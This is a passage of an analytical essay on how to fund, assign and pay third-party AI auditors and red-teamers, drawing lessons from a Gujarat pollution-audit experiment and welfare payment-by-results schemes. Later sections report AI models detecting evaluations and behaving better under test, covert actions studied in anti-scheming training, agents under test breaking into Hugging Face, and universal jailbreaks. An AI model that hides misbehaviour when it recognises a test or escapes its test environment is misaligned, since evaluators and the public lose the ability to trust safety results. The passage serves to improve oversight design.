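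- Engineering colleges carried out back-checks, which are unannounced repeats of part of an auditor's work by another body to test its accuracy. Each reading had a 20 percent chance of a back-check, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

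Late in the second year, the colleges also back-checked a sample of plants audited under the old rules, without warning their auditors. The researchers could then compare the auditors' reports with the colleges' measurements under both schemes.

Under the old rules, 29 percent of audit readings falsely showed compliance. For airborne particles, auditors reported 73 percent of plants just below the legal limit (between 75 and 100 percent of it) and only 7 percent above it. Back-checks found 19 percent just below the limit and 59 percent above it. A plant reported as narrowly complying was unlikely to attract the regulator's attention.

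The new scheme cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent. Auditors still reported 39 percent of particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14 percent in the back-checks.

Plants under the new scheme also polluted less, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. The dirtiest plants made most of the cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations. The share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The average reduction depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old rules. When the researchers capped the most extreme 1 percent of readings, it fell to 0.11 standard deviations, although they had good reason to think those readings were genuine.

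### The same auditors under two sets of rules

The new scheme might have produced better reports because it attracted better auditors. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked under both schemes at once, visiting both plants that had hired them and plants that the researchers had assigned to them. In the first year, 9 of 42 firms did this, and in the second, 15 of 34.

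Comparing each firm with itself removes any fixed difference between firms in honesty or skill. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at plants under the new scheme. Across all firms the gap was 15 points, so the choice of auditors does not explain the result. Nor does the extra income as such, because a firm could have spent it on better work at all its plants. (The researchers also measured each firm's reports against the back-checks directly. That comparison pointed the same way, but it used far fewer readings and was less certain.)

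For anyone designing AI audits, the experiment's most useful result is that firms that gave their paying clients false readings were more honest when somebody else chose them, paid them and checked their work. Designers who looked only for auditors of good character would have missed this improvement.

### Why nobody can say which part worked

The researchers introduced the changes as a package. No plant received random assignment without the flat fee, or back-checks without random assignment, so the experiment cannot show how much each part contributed. The sample of 473 plants was too small to test the parts separately.

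They also argue that the parts depend on one another. If auditors had received more money with no back-checks, they could have kept it without doing better audits. If they had faced back-checks while plants still chose them, a reputation for leniency would still have won them business. If they had been assigned at random but paid the old price, many could not have afforded to take the measurements.

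There is some evidence about the individual parts of the scheme. When bonuses for accuracy began in the second year, reported pollution at plants under the new scheme jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants, interrupting a decline. This suggests the bonuses made auditors more accurate, but something else may have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that auditors who had just had a surprise back-check at a plant under the old rules reported more accurately at such plants afterwards.

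*Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013), a report for the trial's funder, describes a parallel trial of closer government scrutiny. Retired officials roughly doubled inspections at a random half of plants, from two a year to four. The inspectors cited more plants for violations, but a preliminary analysis found no significant fall in pollution. The researchers thought this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

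The whole Gujarat package may be harder to apply to AI. Gujarat had hundreds of plants and dozens of audit firms, while only a handful of companies build frontier models. A second team can measure the same chimney a week later and expect a similar result, but AI testing has no equally settled method. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want to measure. Gujarat's regulator could also punish plants for bad results, and in the year before the study it had cut off the water or electricity of about a tenth of them. An honest audit of an AI developer will change little if nobody who reads it can impose a comparable penalty.

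### The auditor's calculation

Suppose an auditor cares only about money and has found something its client would like to hide. Let p be the chance that someone catches a false report, L the auditor's loss if that happens, and B the value of the business it would lose by delivering an unwelcome report. The auditor expects to make more money by reporting honestly when p × L > B.

The following numbers are invented. An honest report would cost the auditor $300,000 in future profit from this client and $200,000 from other developers that prefer a lenient auditor, so B is $500,000. If caught lying, the auditor would lose its licence and the rest of its business, worth $2 million. The chance of being caught is 2 percent without regular checks and 20 percent with back-checks.

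| Who controls the appointment | Gain from a false report | Expected loss at 2% | Expected loss at 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| The client can dismiss the auditor | $500,000 | $40,000: lying pays | $400,000: lying pays |
| Another body assigns the auditor | $0 | $40,000: honesty pays | $400,000: honesty pays |
| Another body assigns the auditor, but the client offers a $100,000 bribe | $100,000 | $40,000: lying pays | $400,000: honesty pays |

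If the client can dismiss the auditor, honest reporting is in the auditor's interest only when the chance of being caught misreporting exceeds 25 percent. If the client can't, even a small chance is enough, unless the client finds another way to reward the auditor. In that case, frequent checks make the auditor more expensive to bribe. Assigning auditors and back-checking their work therefore works better than doing either alone.

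The same calculation applies to laziness. If an assigned auditor could save $60,000 by skipping tests, skipping them would be profitable if p were 2 percent but not if it were 20 percent. But back-checks deter this only if they can reveal the skipped work. When a second red team finds a fault that the first one missed, the first may have been careless or unlucky, so p will often be lower in AI safety than the rate of back-checks suggests.

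A client can also raise B by buying other services from its auditor. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, give the example of Arthur Andersen, which earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts. Andersen lost everything when the fraud came to light, which shows that damage to an auditor's reputation can make L enormous. But the risk of losing the whole firm did not stop Andersen from ignoring the fraud, so a severe punishment may not deter an auditor that does not expect to be caught.

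### Grants, tax credits and vouchers

Welfare purchasers have tried or proposed several ways of choosing providers. One is the competitive grant, in which officials compare bids and pick a winner. Officials can demand records and reject bidders that a client might not know to avoid, but providers then have reason to court them. Olasky complained in WORLD's *Fighting the good poverty fight* (2007) that Congress had moved money towards "those who befriended the powerful".

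Olasky's circle wanted to give taxpayers and poor people more say in where the money went. One of its central proposals was a $500 tax credit for anyone who gave that amount to a poverty-fighting charity. The taxpayer would choose the charity, and the government would bear the cost through lower tax revenue. Another was a voucher that a poor person could spend on a service of their choice. According to Olasky, the Bush administration dropped the tax credit and used vouchers only in small ways, and the federal grants programme changed little.

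A tax credit draws on the knowledge of many donors, some of whom live near the charity and know its work. But donors do not receive the service and, like Hansmann's famine donor, often cannot check it. Voucher holders use the service themselves, so someone on a job-training course knows whether the trainer turns up and can take the voucher elsewhere. Vouchers work less well for people who cannot judge the service or cannot easily leave, like many nursing-home patients.

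A voucher makes a provider's income depend on pleasing the voucher holder. A provider that serves the holder can do this through good service, but one that inspects the holder can do it by writing a favourable report. If a government gave every AI developer a voucher for a free audit, auditors would still compete for the vouchers, and a reputation for leniency would still attract business. Public money therefore does not remove the conflict of interest if the inspected company chooses its auditor.

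Vouchers would make more sense if they went to people who rely on an audit. A business that buys AI services, or an insurer that covers the damage they cause, loses money if an auditor misses a serious fault. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, founded AVERI, an institute that promotes AI auditing. He expects business customers, insurers and investors to create demand for audits (Kahn 2026, *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute*).

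Some evidence from finance suggests that it matters who pays for an assessment. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two credit-rating agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by investors and the other by the companies issuing the debt. Their ratings differed more when the agency paid by the issuers had more business at stake. But an insurer or customer hiring an auditor would focus first on limiting its own losses, and it may care little about a danger to people who are not its clients. It would also need the developer's permission to send the auditor in.

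### When the developer hires

Developers usually choose their own outside assessors, as in the White House accord. Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which the governor signed on 6 July 2026, requires large developers to retain an independent auditor every year to check their compliance (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act's provisions start in two waves (WSGR Data Advisor, 2026), with most taking effect on 1 January 2027. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the act also contains rules on auditors' independence and experience.

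The best argument for this arrangement is that the developer knows which model needs attention, can bring in specialists before release, and is more likely to cooperate with people it has picked. Developers already buy some testing this way. *Support us*, by the research group Epoch AI, lists model evaluations for xAI in 2025 and a small benchmark pilot for Anthropic in 2024 among the group's commissioned work. There is little wrong with using this arrangement for a safety contractor, because the developer can leave a bad provider, much as someone with a voucher can.

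For an auditor, the same freedom is the weak point, because it makes B large. There are so few frontier developers that an auditor could lose a substantial part of its market by losing one client. Stricter contract terms help only partly. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Lori Trahan's office published in July, would require large developers to retain an auditor every year. Neither side could have a financial interest in the other, and the developer could not make payment depend on the audit's results. This would outlaw the crudest bargain, in which a company pays only for a clean report, but the developer could still hire a different auditor the following year.

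Limiting how long an auditor may serve does not solve this either. Gujarat had a three-year limit, but an auditor that had to leave one plant could take its reputation for leniency to the next.

### When donors pay and the developer grants access

METR takes no money from AI companies. Most of its income comes from donations, and a small part comes from a contract to give technical assistance to the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models. METR's *Why donate?* states that it cannot accept donations made by frontier developers' employees or at their direction.

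METR was once less strict. Its founder, Elizabeth Barnes, wrote in an earlier post, *ElizabethBarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, though not from senior decision-makers, provided they made up less than half of its funding. AVERI still takes donations from non-executive employees of frontier developers, but it studies and promotes audits rather than conducting them.

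METR does accept free use of the companies' models. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and METR investigated. Stan (2026) reports in *California is deciding who may verify AI* that the investigation used about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. METR spent them on a model from the same family as one that had taken part in the attack.

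The credits show that an evaluator can refuse a company's cash and still depend on it financially. Accepting them does not mean that METR softened its findings, and a small non-profit might have struggled to pay for so much computing without them. Barnes acknowledged that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives" and cited free access to models as one example. Several companies provided this access for METR's general research as well as for particular evaluations.

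The strongest argument for donor funding is that the evaluator does not depend on fees from developers. It can publish an unwelcome result without losing the money that pays its staff, and it can study questions that no developer would pay to have answered. Its donors want accurate warnings, or at least have no product to sell, although they may have strong views of their own.

The weak point is that the developer controls access. An evaluator that publishes an embarrassing report might keep all its donors and still be refused access the next time. In the calculation, B is then the value of future access. *Clarifying METR's Auditing Role* lists companies' willingness to give access, and whether governments require it, among the factors that would determine how much third-party evaluation METR could take on. Barnes noted that fundraising also limited METR's hiring while pay at AI companies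 was soaring, and Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable to support a large field of assessors.

### A pooled industry fund

Koivula and Tlaie propose that developers pay into a common AI Assessment Fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. A company might contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI. In 2025, the leading companies' capital spending ranged from about $19 billion to $100 billion, so each would have paid roughly $10 million to $50 million. That is comparable to what large American companies pay for financial audits. An independent non-profit would run the fund, with advice from industry and civil society, and would rotate assessors after a set period.

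Under this plan, the inspected industry would pay into the fund, but no individual developer could dismiss its assessor. The plan is close to the Gujarat design, except that research funders paid for the Gujarat pool and the plants contributed nothing, so that design did not test industry funding. The fund would also grow with the industry's spending, so assessors would not have to rely on a few donors.

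The fund is still a proposal, and its weakness is that the contributors could all want lenient assessments. If six companies each paid a sixth of the budget and one threatened to leave, the fund's managers would have a reason to avoid assessors that company disliked. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the industry's Frontier Model Forum could convene the founders and provide the first money. That might get the fund started sooner, but it would give the companies influence over the rules. A compulsory levy would remove the threat to leave, and a legal right of access would stop a company from paying its share and then keeping the assessor out.

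### When a public body licenses or assigns

Licensing lets a public body decide who may do the work, but the developer still chooses from the approved list. Under assignment, the developer does not make that choice.

In *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework*, Freedman and Hadfield (2026) argue for licensed Independent Verification Organizations. They note that the public learned of several break-ins by AI models only because the companies disclosed them. They support the FRONTIER Act, which would require the largest developers to retain a licensed verifier for continuing assessment. The requirement would cover companies with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Freedman and Hadfield expect it to create a market that draws engineers, auditors and eventually insurers into the field.

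Fathom, an organisation that Freedman co-founded and leads, makes the best case for having several such bodies. Competing verifiers can improve their methods as the science changes, whereas a statute that required one method of testing would soon be out of date. The government can also revoke the licence of a verifier whose work fails in practice.

The bill would raise both p and L. A verifier could lose its licence if a model it had verified did not reach an acceptable level of protection against catastrophe. It would have a defence if it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out, which gives it a strong reason to report problems in writing. Officials could also order an extra assessment at any time to reproduce earlier findings. But the bill would also reduce L by shielding licensed verifiers from most lawsuits over catastrophic harm.

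B would hardly change, because the developer would still hire the verifier and could presumably choose another later. In the invented example, suppose licensing raised the auditor's loss from $2 million to $5 million. At a 20 percent chance of being caught, the expected loss would be $1 million, and the auditor would be better off being honest. At 2 percent, the expected loss would be $100,000, and the auditor would still be better off lying. The licence is therefore a much better safeguard if officials regularly order repeat assessments, but the bill only allows them to do so and does not require a different verifier to carry them out.

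Under Gujarat's old system, auditors also needed official certification, sent their reports to the regulator and could lose their certification for lying, yet plants still bought false readings from them. The FRONTIER Act has tougher conflict-of-interest rules and would require a yearly government report on whether verifiers were independent of the AI industry. These are improvements, but licensed verifiers could still end up competing to be the least demanding.

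At least one company the bill would cover, OpenAI, has endorsed it, as CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee. If it passed, it would also override state rules on third-party audits. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan names the Illinois act as one of the laws affected.

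California has already passed a licensing law, SB 813, which requires a state agency to certify verification organisations by 1 January 2028, Stan reports. According to Transparency Coalition's *These three states laid the foundation for third-party audits*, a companion law bars unregistered firms from auditing AI, and Virginia has asked a legislative commission to recommend a licensing system.

Assigning auditors has less political momentum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse that would accredit auditors, collect fees from industry and assign an auditor to each audit. This is the AI proposal closest to the Gujarat scheme. If it worked well, developers would pay for audits but could not choose a lenient auditor. But the fee structure is opt-in, so a developer that expected a bad report could stay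 out or leave. A clearinghouse would also need back-checks, since an assigned auditor can still take a bribe or do careless work.

Having a public body assign the auditors also has problems. The Federation's memo argues that recent Supreme Court decisions have exposed federal agencies to more partisan influence, and an administration that wanted a quick release could pressure whoever assigned the auditors. With only a few qualified firms, officials might also have to choose between selecting an auditor at random and getting the right expertise. They could draw only from the firms competent to do a particular audit, but that wouldn't help if only one firm understood the relevant biology.

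Governments already pay for some outside expertise and do some testing themselves. Besides the European AI Office's contract with METR, the EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, according to Stan. In the United States, PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a federal standards agency's programme for testing models on unseen data. Neither arrangement has a public body assign an auditor to each frontier developer.

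## Paying for results

Most purchasers can't watch a provider work, so instead of paying for effort, they often pay for outcomes they can count, such as jobs found or faults reported. Payment by results makes the provider bear part of the cost of failure and leaves it free to choose its methods. But the provider will pursue the outcome that earns the fee, which may differ from what the purchaser wanted.

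### Why strong rewards can misfire

The classic analysis of this danger comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. One of their examples is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder. Opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing, because standardised tests mostly measure basic skills. (In 1989 a school caught a teacher in South Carolina giving pupils the answers to a state test to improve her own performance rating.)

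In the simplest version of the model, a worker divides their time between two tasks, and the purchaser can measure the results of only one. The worker receives a fixed salary plus a reward for the measured result. The two tasks are equally tiring per hour, and the worker is willing to do a certain amount of work without any reward. The job is worthless if nobody does the unmeasured task.

If the purchaser pays any reward for the measured task, the worker can earn more with no extra effort by moving hours to it from the unmeasured task. The worker therefore abandons the unmeasured task, and because that task is essential, the purchaser gets nothing of value. A flat salary is better, even though the worker may put in fewer hours, because the worker gains nothing by favouring either task and is willing to divide the hours as the purchaser asks.

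If the unmeasured task is useful but not essential, some reward may still be worthwhile. Call the measured task 1 and the unmeasured task 2. When the worker does some of both, the best reward per unit of measured result is:

α = (B₁ − B₂ × C₁₂/C₂₂) / [1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)]

B₁ and B₂ are the values of a little more effort on each task. C₁₂ measures how much harder extra work on one task becomes as the worker does more of the other, while C₁₁ and C₂₂ measure how quickly each task becomes more tiring. r is how much the worker dislikes risk, and σ² is how much chance affects the measured result. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive, and the reward should be smaller because it draws effort away from task 2. When work on one task makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative and the reward should be larger. The reward should also be smaller when the measure is noisy, because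 the worker's pay then depends more on luck.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also suggest that a purchaser give the easily measured tasks to one worker, with strong rewards, and the others to a second worker on flatter pay. This only works if the tasks can be separated.

### Creaming and parking

Welfare purchasers face a version of this problem when some clients are more likely than others to earn the provider a fee. The provider can concentrate on the most likely clients, which is called creaming, and neglect the least likely, which is called parking. In the invented example below, a state pays a provider for each client who finds a job.

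| Client and fee per job | Finds work unaided | Finds work with help | Cost of help | Extra fee income from helping | Provider's choice | State's cost per extra job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, £4,000 | 50% | 55% | £100 | £200 | Helps | £44,000 |
| Hard, £4,000 | 5% | 20% | £700 | £600 | Parks | No extra jobs |
| Hard, £6,000 | 5% | 20% | £700 | £900 | Helps | £8,000 |

Out of 100 easy clients, 55 find work and the state pays the provider £220,000. Fifty of the 55 would have found work anyway, so the state has paid £44,000 for each of the five extra jobs. Helping a hard client is three times as likely to produce an extra job, but the provider would lose £100 on each one it helped. It therefore leaves the hard clients without help, and still collects £20,000 for the five in every 100 who find work unaided.

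Raising the fee for hard clients to £6,000 changes the provider's choice. The state now pays £120,000 per 100 hard clients and gets 15 extra jobs, which works out at £8,000 per extra job. Any fee above about £4,670 would have been enough to change the provider's choice.

The higher fee stops the parking but leaves a reason for creaming. The provider makes £2,100 on an easy client and £500 on a hard one after paying for the help, so it will fill its places with easy clients if it can choose. The fee for a hard client would have to reach £14,000 before the provider had no preference, and it is cheaper for the state to assign the clients itself.

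The state also has to know who is hard to help. Suppose the hard group includes someone whose chance of getting a job would rise from 1 to 8 percent with the same £700 of help. That help would bring in only £420 in extra fees, so the provider would park this client even at the higher rate.

### American training centres

The Job Training Partnership Act, a US programme for disadvantaged workers that began in 1982, rewarded its more than 600 local centres for results. A centre that met its targets could receive as much as 20 to 30 percent on top of its regular budget, but could not pay the money to staff as bonuses. The main targets were the share of trainees in work and their average wages, measured either when they left the programme or 13 weeks later.

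*The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and Smith, 2002) checked whether these quick measures identified the people whom training had helped most. It used an experiment at 16 centres in which accepted applicants were randomly given access to the programme or denied it for 18 months. It sorted the adults into 43 overlapping groups by characteristics such as age, education and work history, estimated each group's gains from training over 18 and 30 months, and compared those gains with the group's scores on the official measures.

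The scores had almost no correlation with the gains, and in many of the comparisons, groups that scored better had gained less. This may be partly because good training encourages some people to keep studying, which lowers their earnings at first. Employment 13 weeks after the programme had a weak positive relationship with earnings gains among adult men, which was the best result for the official measures. The federal government gave states a statistical model for adjusting targets to local economic conditions and the mix of trainees, but centres still earned rewards for how trainees fared, with no estimate of how they would have fared without training.

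Creaming, or choosing the easier clients, did less economic damage than critics had feared. Among women, the estimated gain from the program was close to zero for the fifth with the lowest earnings, then roughly constant until the top tenth. If most clients gain about the same amount, creaming wastes little money, although it may still be unfair. It looks more wasteful in the worked example because hard clients are assumed to gain three times as much as easy ones.

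Staff did not always act on the financial incentives either. At the centre in Corpus Christi, Texas, caseworkers favoured applicants with poor job prospects, even though this lowered the centre's scores. But research using data from four of the centres in the experiment found that accepted applicants were less likely to be enrolled if they were black, had not finished high school or had not worked recently. *Performance Management of U.S. Job Training Programs* (Barnow and Smith, 2004), a wider review, found that most of the evidence pointed to creaming and other strategic behaviour, and to no increase in the average benefit of training.

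### The Work Programme

Britain tried graded fees on a much larger scale. The Work Programme, which the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) ran from 2011 to 2017, paid contractors to find lasting jobs for long-term unemployed people. DWP expected about 80 percent of payments to depend on outcomes. Contractors earned a fee once a client had worked for a set period, usually three or six months, and more for every further four weeks in work. DWP assigned clients at random to the two or three contractors in each area, so contractors had little opportunity to select clients who were easy to place. They could still give little help to those who were hard to place.

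To discourage parking, DWP put clients into nine groups with different maximum fees. A contractor could earn up to £3,995 for an ordinary jobseeker aged 25 or over and up to £5,900 for a new claimant of Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work.

That was not enough. The National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog, reported in *The Work Programme* (2014) that contractors had planned to spend an average of £1,360 on each new claimant in the health-related group when they bid. They later expected to spend £630, less than the £870 they expected to spend on each person in the largest ordinary group. Of the health-related claimants who had completed the programme, 11 percent had found lasting work. The expected figure was 22 percent, and the figure under earlier schemes was about 12 percent. DWP later accepted that its target had been too high,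 and results for more recent clients were improving.

The fees contractors could earn per client help explain the spending. Among ordinary jobseekers aged 25 or over who had completed the programme, 27 percent had found lasting work. Even if every job had earned the maximum fee, contractors would have received an average of about £1,080 per ordinary client and £650 per health-related client, because the higher fee for health-related clients did not make up for their lower success rate. Some contractors also told the auditors that the payment groups were a poor guide to what a particular person needed, and that lighter contact suited some people who were further from work.

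DWP's second safeguard was to hold contractors to minimum standards of service. But it let them write their own, and the 18 contractors produced 212 standards that DWP could not monitor effectively. Only four contractors set different standards for different groups of clients. In a check of case files, 46 percent of participants had not heard from their contractor in the previous two months, but the sample included people who had already left the programme, so the figure does not measure how many had been parked.

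The bonuses for high performance also went wrong, because they relied on a measure that was very sensitive to changes in the number of people joining the programme. As referrals fell, all 40 contracts were likely to qualify for bonuses in 2014–15, at a cost of £31 million. DWP estimated that an accurate measure would have justified only £6 million.

Payment by results protected the government from some of the cost of failure. By March 2014, DWP had paid £1.4 billion instead of the expected £1.7 billion, because contractors achieved fewer outcomes. DWP's own modelling suggested that the programme would cost about 2 percent less than earlier schemes for similar performance.

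The later official evaluation, DWP's *The Work Programme* (2020), was more favourable. Over two years, participants spent 46 more days in work and 70 fewer days on out-of-work benefits than similar people who had not taken part, and DWP put the return at £3.21 for every £1 spent. But the study covered only jobseekers aged 25 and over who had been claiming for a year, according to FE News. They were the programme's largest group, but the study does not show whether contractors parked claimants with health problems, for whom the programme paid higher fees. It also matched participants with similar non-participants instead of assigning people at random, so differences missing from the records could have affected the results.

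### The French trial

A French experiment compared private providers with public ones more directly. In 2007, France's public employment service and its unemployment insurer each launched intensive counselling for people at risk of long-term unemployment. The public service used its own staff, while the insurer hired private firms. Both programmes offered six months of weekly meetings with an adviser who had at most 40 jobseekers, compared with about 120 in the ordinary service.

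*Private and Public Provision of Counseling to Job Seekers* (Behaghel, Crépon and Gurgand, 2014) followed 43,977 people whom local offices had randomly assigned to the private programme, the public programme or the ordinary service. The private firms received 30 percent of their maximum fee when someone enrolled, 35 percent if that person found a job within six months, and 35 percent if the job lasted six months. The maximum fee ranged from €3,000 to €3,947, depending on the region. The public programme cost about €657 per client.

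After six months, the public programme had raised participants' chance of leaving unemployment for a job by 10.2 percentage points, from about 21 percent, and the private programme by 4.5 points, from about 20 percent. The statistical evidence for a difference between the two was only moderate. It was weaker still for the lasting jobs that earned the firms their full fee, where the gains were 7.2 points for the public programme and 5.0 for the private one. The cost comparison was clearer. By a rough estimate, the private programme increased total spending on counselling and benefits by €1,162 per participant, while the public programme may have saved money.

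The firms enrolled about 40 percent of the people assigned to them, and the public service enrolled 32 percent. The firms earned at least €900 for each enrolment, so they had good reason to sign people up. But there was no sign that they favoured the most employable people (creaming), because those they enrolled were about as employable as the comparison group.

The firms' programme worked least well for the most employable clients, the opposite of the result in the worked example. A firm could leave these clients alone and still collect the fee if they found jobs on their own. The example gives the same result if helping an easy client costs £300 instead of £100, because the help then costs more than the £200 it brings in. So a purchaser cannot assume that a provider will neglect only its hardest cases.

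Incentives probably don't explain the whole gap. The French market was new, and temporary-work agencies did worse against the public service than consultancies did. The public programme's advisers had applied to join it and were highly motivated. The trial included no private firms on a flat fee, so it cannot show how much of the gap came from payment by results.

### Better fees and minimum standards

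Defenders of payment by results can reply that these schemes were badly designed. Fees could follow each client's prospects more closely. In the worked example, a fee of £6,000 makes a neglected client worth helping. Minimum standards could also guarantee everyone some help. The National Audit Office supported this idea, recommending that DWP monitor its standards separately for each payment group to see who was being parked.

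The Public Accounts Committee's *Work programme* also called for control groups, which would show how many clients would have found work without help. DWP could then have paid only for extra jobs. If the state in the example paid its £4,000 fee only for jobs beyond the first 50 per 100 easy clients, each extra job would cost it £4,000. But the provider would lose money if a recession reduced the share of clients who find work without help to 45 percent and the state did not adjust its baseline.

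A provider can fully meet minimum standards without giving much help. Both French programmes required weekly meetings, which are easy to check. An adviser at one private provider described a 30-minute routine of offering coffee, reviewing last week's objectives, setting new ones and showing the client to the door. Minimum standards are therefore better at preventing complete neglect than at producing good work. Behaghel and colleagues credit Australia with going further by monitoring its providers and identifying the weak ones, though they acknowledge that the measures it uses can distort behaviour too.

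### Paying red-teamers by the fault

*This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with third-party evaluators amid questions about the science and the evaluators' independence. Developers can pay red-teamers for their time or for each fault they find. A bounty is an open offer to pay anyone for each fault they report that meets its terms.

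A flat fee per fault encourages red-teamers to look for easy ones. Suppose a shallow fault, such as a rewording that gets one forbidden answer out of a model, takes five hours to find. A deep fault, such as a method that defeats the model's safeguards on many subjects, takes 200 hours. At $500 per fault, the shallow one pays $100 an hour and the deep one $2.50. The developer would have to pay $20,000 to make the deep fault equally attractive, and more if the red-teamer worried about searching for 200 hours and finding nothing.

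Some developers pay people to find serious flaws. In *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards across many topics.

Grading fees is easier for faults than for unemployed people. A developer can reproduce a fault and judge its severity before paying, whereas DWP had to set its fees before it knew how much help each person needed. The developer still has to stop people from splitting one fault into several reports. It may also pay for faults that its own staff would soon have found, the equivalent of jobs that clients would have found unaided. It can estimate how often this happens by having its own team search the same system separately and comparing the team's findings with the faults reported.

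But a price list only covers the kinds of fault the developer has thought of. Someone who warns that the whole test plan overlooks a danger, or who searches carefully and finds nothing, earns nothing. An unclaimed bounty may mean that the safeguards are strong or that skilled people found better-paid work elsewhere. Following Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice about dividing tasks, a developer can offer bounties for faults that are easy to prove and pay a separate team a fixed fee for open-ended review. If one team does both, the bounties will draw its time away from the review.

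### Pass rates and silence

Rewarding a favourable result is worse, because it encourages people not to report faults at all. An auditor that earns a bonus for a clean report has this incentive. A developer creates a similar one if it makes the final payment only when the model is released, or if it ties a manager's bonus to the model's pass rate and lets that manager hire the evaluators.

An evaluator can also raise a pass rate without hiding anything, by choosing easy tests. This resembles creaming, in which a welfare contractor favors the clients who are easiest to help. A fixed test suite prevents this and lets a developer compare one version of a model with the next, but anyone who knows the suite can prepare for it. Suppose a contractor earns more for each of 200 known attacks that a new safeguard blocks. It can earn more by blocking those exact attacks, even if small variations still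 work. The purchaser can detect this by also testing the safeguard on secret attacks. If the safeguard blocks 95 percent of the known attacks but only 70 percent of comparable secret ones, most of the improvement may have come from preparing for the test.

Monitoring contracts can unintentionally discourage firms from raising alarms. Suppose a firm loses $1,000 for every false alarm, and an analyst sees a pattern with a 3 percent chance of being a real attack. Raising the alarm costs the firm $970 on average. Staying quiet is cheaper unless the firm expects to lose more than about $32,000 for missing a real attack. A contract that penalises only false alarms therefore gives the firm a reason to ignore doubtful warnings. The purchaser can plant incidents to penalise misses as well, without waiting for a real attack.

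### Paying for accuracy

Paying for accuracy doesn't reward good or bad news as such. Under Gujarat's accuracy bonuses, an auditor could earn more by correctly reporting heavy pollution.

Suppose an AI auditor believes that a safeguard fails against 8 percent of attacks, and the developer's limit is 5 percent. If the auditor earns a bonus for a pass, it has a reason to report 4 percent. Making it lose money in proportion to the gap between its report and a later back-check would instead give it a reason to report the 8 percent it believes. An unsure auditor would then do best by reporting the figure it thinks the back-check is equally likely to fall above or below.

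An accuracy bonus works for failure rates and other figures that someone else can re-measure. It is less useful for open-ended red-teaming, whose results are harder to repeat. If used too broadly, it could also discourage unusual methods, because an auditor that expects everyone else to run the standard test has a reason to run it too. Auditors' results can also match and still be wrong if the standard test is flawed.

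### When a model can recognise a test

AI models can cause that kind of shared error. If a model can tell a test from ordinary use, it may behave better in the test, and every evaluator who uses a similar test will get the same reassuring result.

In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the best model scored 0.83 and people scored 0.92.

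*Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues, 2025) found evidence that AI models behave differently when they recognise a test. The researchers trained OpenAI models not to take covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information that a user needed. Across 26 tests, the rate of covert actions for one model, o3, fell from 13 percent to 0.4 percent. But the models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in a test. Covert actions became rarer when the researchers increased this awareness in the reasoning, and more common when they reduced it. The researchers could not rule out that part of the improvement came from models recognising the tests. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review led by Yoshua Bengio, concluded that models had come to distinguish tests from real use more often.

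Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 percent of certain situations in real use, but recognises 80 percent of the tests that imitate them and behaves well in all of those. Evaluators will then measure a failure rate of 2 percent. A back-check with the same tests will find about the same rate, so the auditor will earn an accuracy bonus for reporting one-fifth of the true rate.

The American training programme had a similar fault in its measures. A centre could accurately record who had a job after 13 weeks and learn almost nothing about whom the training had helped. But unlike the trainees, a model might change its behaviour because it detects that it is being tested. More tests of the same kind will not fix this, even if more evaluators run them. Purchasers need tests that are harder to tell from ordinary use, and they need to compare the results with records of what the model does after release.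 They could also hold back part of an evaluator's fee until those records exist, but by then the model may already have done harm.

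## What the outside body may see and publish

A developer owns the records of what its model does after release and decides whether an evaluator may read them. An AI auditor is a provider that struggles to see what the developer is doing, which reverses the problem in welfare contracting, where the agency struggles to see what its provider is doing. Because the developer controls the models, the logs and the building, it can shape an audit without asking the auditor to change the report.

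### How welfare agencies check on providers

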